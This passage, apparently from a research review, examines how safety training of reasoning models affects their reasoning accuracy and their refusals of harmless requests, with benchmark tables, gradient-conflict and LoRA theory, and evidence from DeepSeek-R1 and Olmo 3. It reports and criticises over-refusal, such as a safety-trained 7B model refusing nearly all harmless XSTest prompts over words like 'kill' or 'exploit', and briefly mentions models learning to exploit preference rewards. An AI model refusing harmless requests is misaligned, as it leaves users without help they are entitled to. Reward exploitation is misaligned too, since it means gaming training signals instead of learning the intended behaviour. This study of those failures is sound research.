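When one training run rewards both safe responses and correct reasoning, the final reasoning score combines the effects of both. Suppose RL on reasoning problems alone would raise a model's accuracy from 65% to 70%, but adding safety prompts raises it only to 66%. By the usual definition there is no safety tax, because the model scores one point higher than it did before training, even though it scores four points lower than it would have without the safety prompts.

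To measure how much the safety prompts harm reasoning, researchers would need to train a second copy of the model on the same reasoning problems, for the same number of steps, without those prompts. Sun and colleagues make this comparison in their mathematical analysis, which measures the harm from each update against a reasoning-only update, but their results tables compare SAVeR² only with the untrained model and other safety methods. RECAP also lacks results for a reasoning-only model, and 60% of its training prompts were maths problems.

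The hidden gain may be small for some of these models, since extra RL on reasoning did not significantly improve the distilled 1.5B model in re-tests by Hochlehnert and colleagues. SAVeR² trained its smaller models for at most 160 steps, so a large gain is unlikely. The RECAP models did improve on GSM8K by two to three points, so reasoning practice could have hidden a loss of about that size.

Differences in learning rate further complicate the comparison between RL and SFT. SAVeR² used a rate of 0.000005 and TARS used 0.000001, a tenth and a fiftieth of the rate used when training on direct refusals caused a 31-point loss. STAR-1 and RealSafe-R1, which were trained with SFT at low learning rates, lost about as little reasoning ability as models trained with the better RL methods. RL's clearest advantage in these experiments is that it made models safer with a similar loss in reasoning. However,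 it needs far more computing. Peng and colleagues used 32 processors to train an 8B model and 64 to train a 14B model, while Huang and colleagues needed only eight newer processors to fine-tune a 32B model.

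## Refusals of harmless requests

Maths and science benchmarks contain almost nothing that looks dangerous, so a safety-trained model can score as well on them as before even if users notice at once that it refuses ordinary questions containing a word like "kill" or "execute". Coding tests are a partial exception, since Xue and Mirzasoleiman found that training on direct refusals made models refuse some programming problems.

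XSTest uses 250 harmless prompts to measure how often models refuse harmless requests. A judge model labels each response as full compliance, full refusal or partial refusal. Partial refusal covers mixed responses, such as when a model refuses and then answers anyway.

### RealSafe-R1 on XSTest

Zhang and colleagues ran XSTest on all five RealSafe-R1 models, which had kept nearly all their reasoning accuracy after training on 15,000 refusals. The table gives percentages before and after that training. The last column is the share of harmful prompts that the model fully refused minus the share of harmless prompts that it fully refused.

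| Model | MATH-500 | Harmless prompts answered in full | Harmful prompts refused | Gap in refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 86.3 → 86.4 | 78.4 → 18.4 | 35.5 → 85.5 | 17.5 → 13.5 |
| 7B | 93.7 → 94.9 | 90.0 → 9.6 | 35.5 → 98.0 | 27.1 → 9.2 |
| 8B | 91.3 → 91.7 | 90.8 → 56.8 | 24.5 → 87.0 | 17.7 → 51.4 |
| 14B | 94.9 → 95.9 | 94.0 → 74.8 | 24.5 → 87.0 | 19.7 → 63.4 |
| 32B | 95.9 → 95.7 | 94.0 → 79.2 | 26.5 → 81.0 | 21.7 → 62.2 |

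After safety training, the 7B model's maths score rose by about a point, but the number of harmless prompts it answered in full fell from 225 to 24. The share of harmless prompts that the 32B model fully refused rose from 4.8% to 18.8%. Zhang and colleagues call the increase in refusals "slight", which understates even the 32B result. In one example, the original 32B model gave a structured answer to "How do I best execute a risky plan?", but the trained one refused.

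After safety training, a model can refuse more prompts because it has become better at recognizing harmful ones or because it has become more likely to refuse any prompt. The gap between its refusal rates on harmful and harmless prompts helps to separate these two effects. The three larger models got better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones. The two smaller models did not, and the 7B model now refuses nearly every prompt in the test, harmful or not.

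Refusal rates on XSTest are higher than users would see in practice, because every harmless prompt in it resembles a harmful one. A model that refuses 89% of these prompts may still answer most everyday requests.

### Causes of over-refusal

Zhang and colleagues suspect that models refused harmless requests because the training data didn't include any. All 15,000 of their examples end in a refusal, so a model could fit them perfectly by refusing every request.

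In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue that a model learns to associate refusal with cues in the training prompts, and that these "refusal triggers" include harmless as well as harmful wording. For example, a model should refuse to explain how to break into a neighbour's computer, but a training prompt with that request also contains "how to", "break into" and "computer". If the model sees such phrases only before refusals, it doesn't learn that they can be harmless.

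Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *DeShortcut-Align*, tracked a similar process during RL. In the first 40 steps, the safety reward and over-refusal both rose quickly. Between steps 40 and 100, over-refusal kept rising even though the reward was already close to its maximum. They attribute this later rise to the model learning to refuse requests containing sensitive words such as "exploit", regardless of what the user wanted. After about step 100, nearly every response earned full reward, so the model had little left to learn from. A reward for safety alone can't correct over-refusal, because a model that refuses everything earns the maximum.

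These accounts are plausible but incomplete. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) notes that existing methods do little to explain why models trained with correct safety labels still refuse harmless requests.

### Over-refusal by method

Sun and colleagues compared several methods on a distilled 7B model. They used harmless prompts from XSTest and two similar collections, OKTest and FalseReject. The table gives the percentage of harmless prompts each model refused and its average safety rate on WildJailbreak and StrongREJECT.

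| Training | XSTest | OKTest | FalseReject | Average refused | Safety rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 3 | 8 | 4.7 | 51.7 |
| SafeChain | 0 | 0 | 6 | 2.0 | 59.3 |
| SAVeR², with harmless prompts | 10 | 18 | 39 | 22.3 | 96.1 |
| STAR-1 | 30 | 24 | 51 | 35.0 | 94.3 |
| SAVeR², without harmless prompts | 42 | 36 | 65 | 47.7 | 99.0 |
| R1-ACT | 39 | 35 | 73 | 49.0 | 78.8 |
| RealSafe-R1 | 61 | 44 | 89 | 64.7 | 97.1 |

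Every score on the harmless prompts is a whole percentage, which suggests that each test used 100 prompts. If so, an average near 50% has a standard error of about three points. That is small enough to distinguish RealSafe-R1 from STAR-1, but not R1-ACT from the version of SAVeR² without harmless prompts.

RealSafe-R1 refused 61% of the XSTest prompts here, compared with 88.8% in the original report. The model without safety training also refused fewer, 3% instead of 8.4%, so the prompts sampled or the judge probably differed.

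SafeChain's refusal rate is the lowest in the table, even lower than the untrained model's, but its safety rate is also the lowest of any trained model. More than half of its examples are answers to harmless prompts, which may teach a model to comply in general. In tests by Chen and colleagues, training on SafeChain made two Qwen3 models safer against several kinds of jailbreak but less safe on StrongREJECT. The share of StrongREJECT prompts they failed to refuse rose from about 26% to 52% for the 4B model and to 41% for the 8B model.

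The amount of harmless data doesn't explain the whole ranking. R1-ACT includes 100 harmless examples and STAR-1 has none, yet the model trained on R1-ACT refused more harmless prompts and was less safe.

### Harmless look-alikes in training

The usual remedy is to add harmless prompts that closely resemble the harmful ones, so that wording alone no longer predicts a refusal. Wang and colleagues built such a set for STAR-1:

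1. GPT-4o rewrote each of the 1,000 harmful prompts as a harmless one with similar wording. For instance, its instructions turn "How to break into a house?" into "How to break into a locked Excel spreadsheet?"
2. DeepSeek-R1 wrote a reasoning trace and an answer for each new prompt.
3. GPT-4o scored the results from 1 to 5 for safety, quality of reasoning and willingness to answer. Only the 915 examples with full marks on all three stayed in the set.

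The researchers added 100, 500 or all 915 of the harmless requests that resemble harmful ones to STAR-1 and trained two distilled models, apparently the 7B and 8B. On XSTest, they counted a full answer as one point and a partial refusal as half a point. With all 915 added, the average compliance score rose from 68.9% to 78.1%, while the safety rate fell from 94.0% to 90.3%.

The look-alikes also raised average reasoning accuracy by 0.9 points. If that gain is real, it made up almost half of the two points these models had lost in safety training.

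Sun and colleagues got a larger effect with RL. They had the model assess harmless prompts from FalseReject for risk, as it did with harmful prompts, before concluding that it should answer. A judge rewarded a correct assessment, agreement between the trace and the answer, and a useful answer. The average refusal rate fell from 47.7% to 22.3%, and the safety rate fell by 2.9 points.

The improvement on FalseReject could partly reflect familiarity, because the training prompts came from that dataset. But refusals fell even further on XSTest, from 42% to 10%, so the improvement seems to generalize beyond FalseReject.

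Both remedies made the models somewhat less safe. Unsafe responses rose from 6.0% to 9.7% with STAR-1 and from 1.0% to 4.0% with SAVeR², which are small drops in the safety rate but large relative increases in unsafe responses. For 1,000 harmful prompts and 1,000 harmless prompts that look harmful, the STAR-1 remedy would lead to 37 more unsafe responses and about 92 fewer refusals, counting partial refusals as half. The SAVeR² remedy would lead to 29 more unsafe responses and 253 fewer refusals. The tests differ, but SAVeR² appears to have prevented more refusals for each unsafe response it added.

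#### Choosing the words to reuse

*DeShortcut-Align* builds look-alikes around the particular words that trigger refusals. To find them, Liu and colleagues mask one word of a harmful prompt at a time and measure how much the probability of the model's refusal changes:

$$\left|\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{t \in A}\bigl(\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid \tilde{x}) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x)\bigr)\right|.$$

Here $x$ is the original prompt, $\tilde{x}$ is the prompt with one word masked, and $A$ is the set of tokens in the refusal. The formula omits the reasoning trace and earlier tokens, which are the same in both terms. If masking "exploit" lowered the average log-probability by 0.7, each token of the refusal would be about half as likely, so "exploit" would be a strong trigger.

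GPT-4o then writes harmless requests that contain the strongest triggers, such as questions about defending a system against an attack. DeepSeek-R1 answers them, and during RL the model being trained loses reward if it refuses them. Liu and colleagues report that the whole method cut over-refusal by more than 58% on 7B and 14B models. The method also trains the model to make the same decision when the chat template around the prompt is hidden, so the harmless requests may not account for the entire reduction.

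### Over-refusal with ten examples

A smaller safety dataset might cause less over-refusal, as well as less damage to reasoning. Xie and colleagues tested s1.1-7B on XSTest after training it on either ten safety examples or about 1,000. They used the original datasets in this test, so the results don't show whether rewriting examples in the model's own words affects over-refusal. The table gives the percentage of harmless prompts that the model did not refuse.

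| Dataset | 10 examples | About 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 51.8 | 49.8 |
| STAR-1 | 30.2 | 49.2 |
| R1-ACT | 43.8 | 81.2 |

The untrained model refused none of these prompts. Training on ten examples led to about as much over-refusal as training on 1,000 for DirectRefusal, and more for the other two datasets. Xie and colleagues found that the models trained on DirectRefusal and STAR-1 relied heavily on stock phrases from the training data.

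The R1-ACT model improved most when trained on the full dataset instead of ten examples. The ten examples were all harmful, while the full dataset also includes harmless ones. Xie and colleagues credit this mixture for the improvement. This is plausible, but the number of examples also changed, and STAR-1 improved by 19 points without any harmless examples.

Results from the full datasets also show why a reasoning score can't replace a test of over-refusal. The models trained on STAR-1 and R1-ACT had the same average safety rate, 98.4%, on three sets of harmful prompts. The R1-ACT model lost more than twice as much reasoning accuracy as the STAR-1 model, but it answered many more harmless prompts. However, on a fourth safety test, BeaverTails, it gave harmful responses to 40.0% of prompts, compared with 17.1% for the STAR-1 model.

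### A comparison on three measures

A fair comparison of reasoning models therefore needs at least three results for each one: safety on harmful prompts, compliance with harmless ones, and reasoning accuracy. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), an audit of many language models, analyses the first two together.

Zhang and colleagues published all three for the distilled 8B model and tested RealSafe-R1 and SafeChain under the same settings. The reasoning average covers MATH-500, AIME 2024, GPQA Diamond and LiveCodeBench.

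| Measure | Before training | SafeChain | RealSafe-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT score, 0 to 1 (lower is safer) | 0.36 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| XSTest harmful prompts refused | 24.5% | 25.0% | 87.0% |
| XSTest harmless prompts answered in full | 90.8% | 97.6% | 56.8% |
| Average reasoning accuracy | 55.4% | 52.7% | 54.6% |

The main tradeoff between RealSafe-R1 and SafeChain is that RealSafe-R1 refused far more harmful prompts, while SafeChain answered far more harmless questions. Their reasoning was roughly level. RealSafe-R1 scored 1.9 points higher on the reasoning tests overall, but that lead came entirely from AIME, the smallest test. SafeChain was ahead by an average of 0.8 points on the other three.

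Whether RealSafe-R1 or SafeChain is the better choice depends on who uses the model. On XSTest, RealSafe-R1 refuses 62 more of every 100 harmful prompts than SafeChain but fully answers 41 fewer of every 100 harmless ones. Many developers would accept that trade-off if both kinds of prompt were equally common. If harmless requests that resemble harmful ones were ten times as common as harmful requests, RealSafe-R1 would fully answer between six and seven fewer harmless requests than SafeChain for each additional harmful one it refused. That might be unacceptable for a service used by security researchers or nurses, who often have good reasons to ask about attacks or overdoses.

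Combining safety and willingness to answer harmless prompts into one score can hide the trade-off between them. Sun and colleagues use the harmonic mean of the safety rate and the share of harmless prompts that a model doesn't refuse. By that measure, the 7B model without safety training scores 67.0 and RealSafe-R1 scores 51.4, even though the first model responded unsafely to almost half of the harmful prompts.

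SAVeR² with harmless prompts has the highest harmonic mean, 85.9. The published reasoning scores seem to come from the version without those prompts, so the version with them still needs its own reasoning test.

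## Mathematical models of the loss

A language model uses the same weights for refusal and reasoning, so a change that improves one can harm the other. Researchers have modelled this interference by comparing the directions in which safety training and reasoning training would move the weights, by counting the directions an update can use, and by measuring how much the safety and capability data overlap. These mathematical models leave out most of what a language model does, so their results depend on simplifying assumptions.

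### Conflicting gradients

As in the definition of the safety tax, $J(\theta)$ is the average reasoning reward of a model with weights $\theta$. The gradient $g_r = \nabla J(\theta)$ is the direction in which a small change to the weights raises $J$ fastest. Let $g_s$ be the corresponding direction for the safety reward. A safety step with learning rate $\eta$ moves the weights from $\theta$ to $\theta + \eta g_s$. For small $\eta$, a first-order expansion gives

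$$J(\theta + \eta g_s) \approx J(\theta) + \eta\,\langle g_r, g_s\rangle.$$

The inner product $\langle g_r, g_s\rangle$ multiplies the two vectors weight by weight and adds the results. It is negative when the vectors point more than 90 degrees apart, and the safety step then makes reasoning worse.

SAVeR² (Sun and colleagues) removes the conflict by replacing $g_s$ with the closest direction $\tilde g$ that satisfies $\langle \tilde g, g_r\rangle \ge 0$. If $g_s$ already satisfies this, it stays as it is. Otherwise, the closest allowed direction has an inner product of zero with $g_r$, and the shortest way to reach it is to add a multiple of $g_r$. Setting $\langle g_s + \lambda g_r,\, g_r\rangle = 0$ gives $\lambda = -\langle g_s, g_r\rangle / \lVert g_r\rVert^2$, the coefficient in SAVeR²'s gradient correction.

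Suppose a model has two weights, with $g_r = (1, 0)$ and $g_s = (-0.6, 0.8)$. The inner product is −0.6, so a step along $g_s$ with a learning rate of 0.1 would lower the reasoning reward by about 0.06. The projection adds 0.6 times $g_r$, which gives $(0, 0.8)$, and the step no longer lowers the reasoning reward to first order. Safety then improves at 64% of its original rate. If the two goals were almost opposed, with $g_s = (-0.99, 0.14)$, the projection would remove 98% of the progress on safety.

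#### The remaining second-order loss

A step of finite size can still lower $J$, because the gradient changes along the way. Sun and colleagues assume that it changes by at most $L$ times the distance moved. Their full update is $\tilde g_t + \beta g_{r,t}$ at step $t$, where $\beta$ is the weight on the reasoning gradient. Its first-order effect on $J$ is never negative, so only the second-order terms can add up to a loss. Over $N$ steps with learning rates $\eta_t$, the safety tax $T$ satisfies

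$$T \le \frac{L}{2}\sum_{t=0}^{N-1} \eta_t^2\,\lVert \tilde g_t + \beta g_{r,t}\rVert^2.$$

If the gradients stayed the same size, halving the learning rate and doubling the number of steps would halve this bound. That is consistent with the small losses in experiments with low learning rates. Without a value for $L$, however, the bound gives no figure in percentage points. It also assumes plain gradient steps, while AdamW rescales the update to each weight separately, which can make a corrected step conflict with reasoning again.

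#### Problems outside the sample

A more serious limitation is that training estimates $g_r$ from a small batch, while $J$ covers every reasoning problem of interest. Even within the batch, the projection protects only the average reward. Suppose problem A has the gradient $(2, 1)$ and problem B has $(0, -1)$. Their average is $(1, 0)$, so the corrected step is again $(0, 0.8)$. This step raises the reward on A at a rate of 0.8 and lowers the reward on B at the same rate.

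SAVeR² first drops the most conflicting problems, so it would discard B here. The corrected step then becomes $(-0.44, 0.88)$, which keeps 97% of the progress on safety and leaves the reward on A unchanged. But the reward on B falls at a rate of 0.88, and the average reward falls at 0.44, compared with 0.6 without any correction. In this example, filtering therefore removes most of the protection that the projection was meant to provide.

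Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, measured how narrow such protection can be in a 7B Qwen chat model. Their method, OGPSA, calculates one gradient from 200 examples of helpful answers and another from 200 truthful ones. It removes every part of the safety update that lies along either gradient, whether or not the two conflict. They trained the model with direct preference optimization (DPO), which teaches it to prefer one response to another.

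Ordinary DPO lowered the model's score on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, from 3.3% to 1.6%. Protecting only the helpfulness gradient gave a score of 1.9%, while protecting only the truthfulness gradient gave 3.2%. The gradients also go out of date as the weights change. Recomputing them every five steps gave a score of 3.4%, compared with 1.5% when using gradients from the start of training. The pattern fits the first-order argument, though scores this low are a poor measure of truthfulness in general.

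Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, get a stronger guarantee by protecting a layer's outputs. Let $W$ be the layer's weight matrix, and let each column of $K$ hold the layer's input for one token of stored text from general tasks. Their method, NSPO, allows only changes $\Delta$ for which $\Delta K = 0$, so

$$(W + \Delta)K = WK.$$

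The outputs on the stored text then stay the same however large $\Delta$ is. The stored inputs usually have some component in every direction, so no nonzero $\Delta$ keeps the outputs exactly the same. NSPO therefore treats directions in which the inputs have only small components as free, which makes the guarantee approximate. The guarantee still doesn't cover a new problem whose inputs differ from the stored ones.

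### Low-rank updates and forgetting

Xue and Mirzasoleiman explain LoRA's success on reasoning models with a simpler picture, in which reasoning and safety are both linear regression tasks. Each input $x$ is the sum of a signal $z$ and noise $\xi$. The signal uses a limited set of directions, and the noise uses all the others. The correct answer is $y = z^\top \Theta$, where the matrix $\Theta$ is the rule to learn. A model with weight matrix $W$ predicts $x^\top W$, and its loss is the average squared error:

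$$s^2\,\lVert P(W - \Theta)\rVert^2 + \sigma^2\,\lVert P_\perp W\rVert^2.$$

Here $s$ and $\sigma$ are the scales of the signal and the noise, $P$ keeps the part of a matrix that acts on the signal directions, and $P_\perp$ keeps the rest. The first term penalizes wrong answers, and the second penalizes any response to noise.

The model starts with the reasoning rule, $W = \Theta_b$, where $b$ stands for the base task. It then trains only on the safety task, whose rule is $\Theta_f$. Xue and Mirzasoleiman assume that the two tasks' signals lie in perpendicular directions and that each task has some noise, which is far weaker than the other task's signal. They scale both tasks so that a model that always predicts zero has a loss of $C$.

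Under these assumptions, full fine-tuning run to convergence ends at $W = \Theta_f$. The safety loss is then zero, but the loss on the base task is at least $C$, no better than the loss from predicting zero. Because safety inputs contain only noise in the directions used for reasoning, erasing the reasoning weights slightly lowers the safety loss, and training eventually erases them all.

The reasoning weights can take a long time to shrink. Each training step multiplies the remaining safety error by $1 - 2\eta s^2$ and the remaining reasoning weights by $1 - 2\eta\sigma^2$, where $s$ and $\sigma$ now belong to the safety task. With $\eta = 0.1$, $s = 1$ and $\sigma = 0.01$, 20 steps remove 99% of the safety error and only 0.04% of the reasoning weights. Losing half of the reasoning weights would take about 35,000 steps. In the model, stopping early would therefore protect reasoning just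 as well as LoRA. Safety fine-tuning often lasts a few hundred updates or fewer, so with noise this weak the model can't explain why a short run does so much damage.

#### The cost of excess rank

LoRA limits the update to rank $r$. Let $r_f$ be the rank of the safety rule $\Theta_f$, which is the smallest rank that can express it exactly, and call $r - r_f$ the excess rank. Let $D$ be the intrinsic dimension of $\Theta_b$, which is another name for its stable rank. If $r$ is at least $r_f$, LoRA learns the safety task almost perfectly, and its loss on the base task is at most

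$$C\,\frac{r - r_f}{D},$$

plus a term that vanishes along with the noise. This result needs one more assumption, that the strongest direction of the reasoning rule exceeds the weakest direction of the safety rule by a factor of less than $s/\sigma$. LoRA then spends its first $r_f$ directions on learning the safety rule. Any spare directions erase the strongest parts of the reasoning rule, for the same reason that full fine-tuning erases all of it. A complex skill spreads its strength over many directions, so it loses only a small share when a few of them disappear.

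With an excess rank of 3, the bound depends on the intrinsic dimension as follows:

| Intrinsic dimension of the base task | Bound on the base-task loss |
|---|---|
| 1.2 | $2.5\,C$ |
| 15.5 | $0.19\,C$ |
| 118.5 | $0.025\,C$ |

The first bound is uninformative, because erasing the whole reasoning rule raises the loss by only about $C$. Xue and Mirzasoleiman simulated the model at these three dimensions. At 1.2, no rank gave a low loss on both tasks. At 15.5, only a narrow range of ranks did, and at 118.5, a wide range did.

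LoRA also needs the safety task to be simple. If the safety rule has intrinsic dimension $D_f$, a rank-$r$ update leaves a safety loss of at least $C(1 - r/D_f)$. A rank-1 update to a task of dimension 4 would therefore leave at least three-quarters of the loss. Rank-1 updates succeed in real models, which is consistent with the safety task being simple. The evidence that reasoning is high-dimensional is weaker, because Xue and Mirzasoleiman infer this from the complexity of reasoning. The stable rank of the weight changes from reasoning training would give at least a rough measure of its dimension.

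The model does fit two findings from the LoRA experiments. In the model, full fine-tuning changes the weights by $\Theta_f - \Theta_b$, a broad change because it erases a broad skill. This matches the high stable ranks measured after full fine-tuning. The model also predicts that too high a rank harms reasoning, as happened at rank 64. But safety also fell at rank 64, which the model doesn't explain.

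#### Tests on chat models

The theory predicts that LoRA helps less when the skill to preserve is simple. To test this, Xue and Mirzasoleiman trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a chat model without reasoning training, to refuse harmful requests. They measured its other abilities with COPA, MultiRC and CB, three tests of language understanding. As predicted, LoRA no longer gave a good balance between safety and ability.

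This is weak confirmation because the experiment changed much more than the skill's complexity. The model was about a fifth the size of the smallest reasoning model in their main experiments, it came from an older Qwen generation, and the tests were different. A small model may have less capacity for a new behaviour. They also didn't measure the intrinsic dimension of either skill, so the experiment can't link LoRA's failure to intrinsic dimension.

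Sun, Zhang and colleagues provide a further check with two larger chat models. The table gives percentage scores on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, such as limits on length or format.

| Model | Safety training | Before | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | SFT | 67.3 | 57.1 | 51.2 |
| Llama 8B | DPO | 67.3 | 41.2 | 59.0 |
| Llama 8B | SFT, then DPO | 67.3 | 43.3 | 16.8 |
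| Qwen 7B | SFT | 64.3 | 57.3 | 51.4 |
| Qwen 7B | DPO | 64.3 | 63.2 | 61.6 |
| Qwen 7B | SFT, then DPO | 64.3 | 51.9 | 29.4 |

LoRA preserved less of this ability than full fine-tuning in five of the six comparisons, which agrees with the theory. However, the learning rate for LoRA was 0.0001, a hundred times the 0.000001 used for full fine-tuning. LoRA normally needs a higher rate, but a difference this large could explain much of the result.

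### Overlap between safety and capability data

In *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) study the reverse order, in which a developer adds a capability to a safe model. Their main result is that the trade-off depends on how much the safety and capability data overlap and how sensitive the original model's loss is to small changes in its weights.

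The first part concerns training that minimizes the capability loss plus $\lambda$ times the loss on a set of safety examples. Let $G$ be the amount by which the trained model's capability loss exceeds the lowest possible value. Then

$$G \le \lambda \sum_{x} p(x)\,\text{KL}\bigl(\mu_s(x)\,\|\,\mu_c(x)\bigr),$$

where the sum includes only prompts $x$ that can occur in both datasets. Here $p(x)$ is the probability of $x$ in the safety data, and $\mu_s(x)$ and $\mu_c(x)$ are the distributions of target answers to $x$ in the safety and capability data. Suppose shared prompts make up 10% of the safety data, the answers to them differ by a KL divergence of 2, and $\lambda$ is 0.5. The capability loss is then at most 0.1 above its minimum. A larger $\lambda$ gives a better guarantee of safety but a weaker one for capability.

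The starting weights don't appear in this bound, so it also applies to a reasoning model that trains on safety and reasoning data together, provided that training reaches the best solution. Harmful requests and maths problems have no prompts in common, so the bound on the loss is zero. But the proof assumes that a single model can give the ideal answer to every prompt in both datasets. This rules out the interference that the gradient argument describes, between different prompts that use the same weights. The bound also doesn't cover a second stage of training on safety data alone, which the experiments with the largest losses used.

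The second part keeps the new weights within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the original ones. If the safety loss changes by at most $M$ per unit of distance, it can rise by at most $M\varepsilon$. The same argument applies to the reasoning loss during safety training, so a short enough safety update can do only limited damage to reasoning. Chen, Shen and colleagues also derive a minimum gain in capability under this limit. That result can't hold for every $\varepsilon$, because the proof needs room for a step of a certain length, and at $\varepsilon = 0$ the model can't change at all.

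Despite the paper's title, its four theorems don't prove that a trade-off is unavoidable, because they give only upper bounds on the damage and no lower bounds. The experiments, on Llama-2-7B, also only loosely resemble safety training, because their safety data was Orca, a collection of general instructions with answers from GPT-4. As predicted, the capability loss was closest to its minimum for a dataset of code changes, which overlaps little with Orca. Keeping the model close to its original weights protected performance on Orca but limited what the model could learn.

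Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested this kind of restriction with real safety measures. They used SafeLoRA, which projects LoRA updates onto directions that separate aligned from unaligned models. On both Llama models, it improved safety but consistently lowered capability, as the theory would suggest. The Qwen models behaved differently, and one 8B model became both less safe and less accurate after SafeLoRA training on a science dataset. The trade-off therefore depends on details of the model that appear in the bounds as unknown constants.

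### One effect or several

These theories mostly describe the same interference in different ways. In Xue and Mirzasoleiman's linear model, the sum $\Theta_b + \Theta_f$ performs almost perfectly on both tasks. LoRA reaches this sum when its rank is exactly right. An exact null-space projection also reaches it, by preventing any change in the directions that reasoning uses. Mixed training would come close, since each task's data would correct errors on that task. All three theories thus allow for a model that is both safe and good at reasoning, and they suggest different ways to train one.

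The models differ on where the damage begins. The linear model starts at the best possible weights for reasoning, where $g_r$ is zero, so the first safety step causes no first-order conflict and only second-order damage. Once the weights have moved, $g_r$ points back towards the starting point, and further steps in the same direction conflict with it. In this model, projection would therefore help only after the weights have drifted. Real reasoning models are probably not at an exact optimum, so they may face a conflict from the first step.

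*Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global* (2026) found that the conflict between safety and general ability varies between attention heads, the separate units within an attention block. Training only selected heads with projected gradients balanced the two better than projecting gradients across the whole model. On a Mistral model, projection raised the MMLU score from 27.8% to 51.4% when the most conflict-prone heads were trained. Training the safest heads with projection gave 53.5%. Selecting heads and projecting gradients therefore seem to help in partly separate ways.

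Recording gradient conflicts during ordinary safety training would not settle which theory is right, because if the steps are small, the first-order changes add up to nearly the whole change in $J$, whatever its cause. A better experiment would train one reasoning model on DirectRefusal using full fine-tuning and rank-1 LoRA, each with and without projection. All four versions would need the same safety rate and the same total size of weight change, since a smaller change could protect reasoning by itself.

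If conflict with reasoning gradients causes most of the loss, projection should prevent most of it in full fine-tuning and add little to LoRA. If the number of directions matters more, LoRA should keep its advantage over full fine-tuning with projection. Calculating the projection from maths problems and testing the models on science and code as well would show how far the protection extends. If all four versions lost about the same amount, the cause would more likely be the size of the update or what the examples teach. None of these theories accounts for habits such as ending every trace after one line, which a model could learn from DirectRefusal through a very small change to its weights.

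## What released models show

Most of the reasoning losses reported so far come from studies in which researchers downloaded a finished model and trained it further. Developers control the whole training process, so they can mix safety examples with maths problems, continue reasoning training afterwards, and discard any version that scores badly. A few have published scores from successive stages of training, which give some idea of whether their safety training harms reasoning.

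### DeepSeek-R1's last stage

DeepSeek-R1's final round of RL, which mixed safety and reasoning rewards, lasted 1,700 steps. The rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness were used only in the last 400 steps. *DeepSeek-R1* gives scores, as percentages, from before and after the whole round.

| Test | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 78.1 | 79.8 | +1.7 |
| MATH-500 | 95.4 | 97.3 | +1.9 |
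| GPQA Diamond | 71.2 | 71.5 | +0.3 |
| LiveCodeBench | 64.6 | 65.9 | +1.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing bugs in real software) | 45.6 | 49.2 | +3.6 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 24.9 | 30.1 | +5.2 |
| Chinese SimpleQA | 66.9 | 63.7 | −3.2 |

Scores rose on 18 of the 21 measures in the full table, including every maths and coding measure. Scores on two versions of MMLU fell by 0.2 points each, and the only larger drop was on Chinese SimpleQA. A general loss of factual knowledge probably doesn't explain that drop, because the score on the English version rose. The model may have started declining to answer some of the Chinese questions.

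By the usual definition, then, R1 had no safety tax in maths or coding. But DeepSeek added the safety reward only for the last 400 steps, after 1,300 steps without it, and the table has no scores from just before the change. If the AIME score had risen from 78.1% to 82% during those 1,300 steps and then fallen to 79.8% during the last 400, the table would look the same.

DeepSeek isolated the effect of a different reward, for keeping the reasoning trace in a single language, by training with and without it. The reward slightly lowered performance. The same experiment with the safety reward would directly measure any loss in reasoning performance it causes.

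The amount of safety training also matters. DeepSeek kept the last phase of R1's training short because longer training on the preference rewards could teach the model to exploit them. It rates R1's safety on its own as moderate, about level with GPT-4o, and reports better safety when a separate risk-control system runs alongside it. That system doesn't change the model's weights, so it can't damage reasoning the way fine-tuning can. R1 is therefore weak evidence about how stronger safety training would affect reasoning.

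### Safety data in Olmo 3

The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, publishes its training data and its intermediate and finished models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the institute's Olmo 3 Think reasoning models, which have 7 and 32 billion parameters. The institute trained them with SFT on reasoning traces, then DPO, then RL.

Safety prompts made up about 90,000 of the 2.27 million SFT examples for the 7B model (4%) and about 12,000 of the 200,000 DPO pairs (6%). The RL data have no safety category. In the laboratory pipeline, by contrast, safety training comes last and contains nothing else. If the safety examples did weaken Olmo's reasoning, later training on maths and code could have restored it.

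To choose the SFT mix, the team trained one model on 100,000 reasoning examples, then trained others on the same examples plus up to 100,000 from one other category each. Safety was one of these categories, so this is a rare case of a developer comparing models trained with and without safety data. The last column gives the range of results when the added data was instead multilingual text, chat, instruction following, or a set of verified problems. All figures are percentages.

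| Test | Reasoning examples only | With safety data | With other data |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 74.6 | 74.2 | 74.0 to 82.0 |
| GPQA | 31.0 | 30.1 | 31.3 to 35.5 |
| HumanEval | 35.4 | 31.7 | 25.0 to 39.6 |
| MBPP | 34.7 | 33.1 | 33.9 to 39.7 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 21.0 | 22.0 | 22.7 to 27.8 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning) | 48.7 | 49.7 | 53.3 to 55.7 |
| MMLU | 52.4 | 53.8 | 54.4 to 66.5 |

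The average over these seven tests fell only from 42.5% to 42.1%. The largest drop, on HumanEval, was six problems, and three of the four other additions lowered that score more. Adding almost any text other than code may weaken coding a little at this scale.

Reasoning held up even though safety prompts made up nearly half of this mix, if the team used all of its roughly 90,000. That is a far higher share than in the final model. The safety responses also came from another model, DeepSeek-R1. The experiment is limited, though, because it used a checkpoint of the older Olmo 2, whose scores were low on most tests, and each mix has only one score per test.

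The stage-by-stage scores for the 32B model show safety and reasoning rising together. The safety score is the developer's own, and higher is safer.

| Version | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA | Safety score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 73.5 | 66.2 | 75.8 | 55.7 | 64.8 |
| After DPO | 76.0 | 70.7 | 81.9 | 57.6 | 65.3 |
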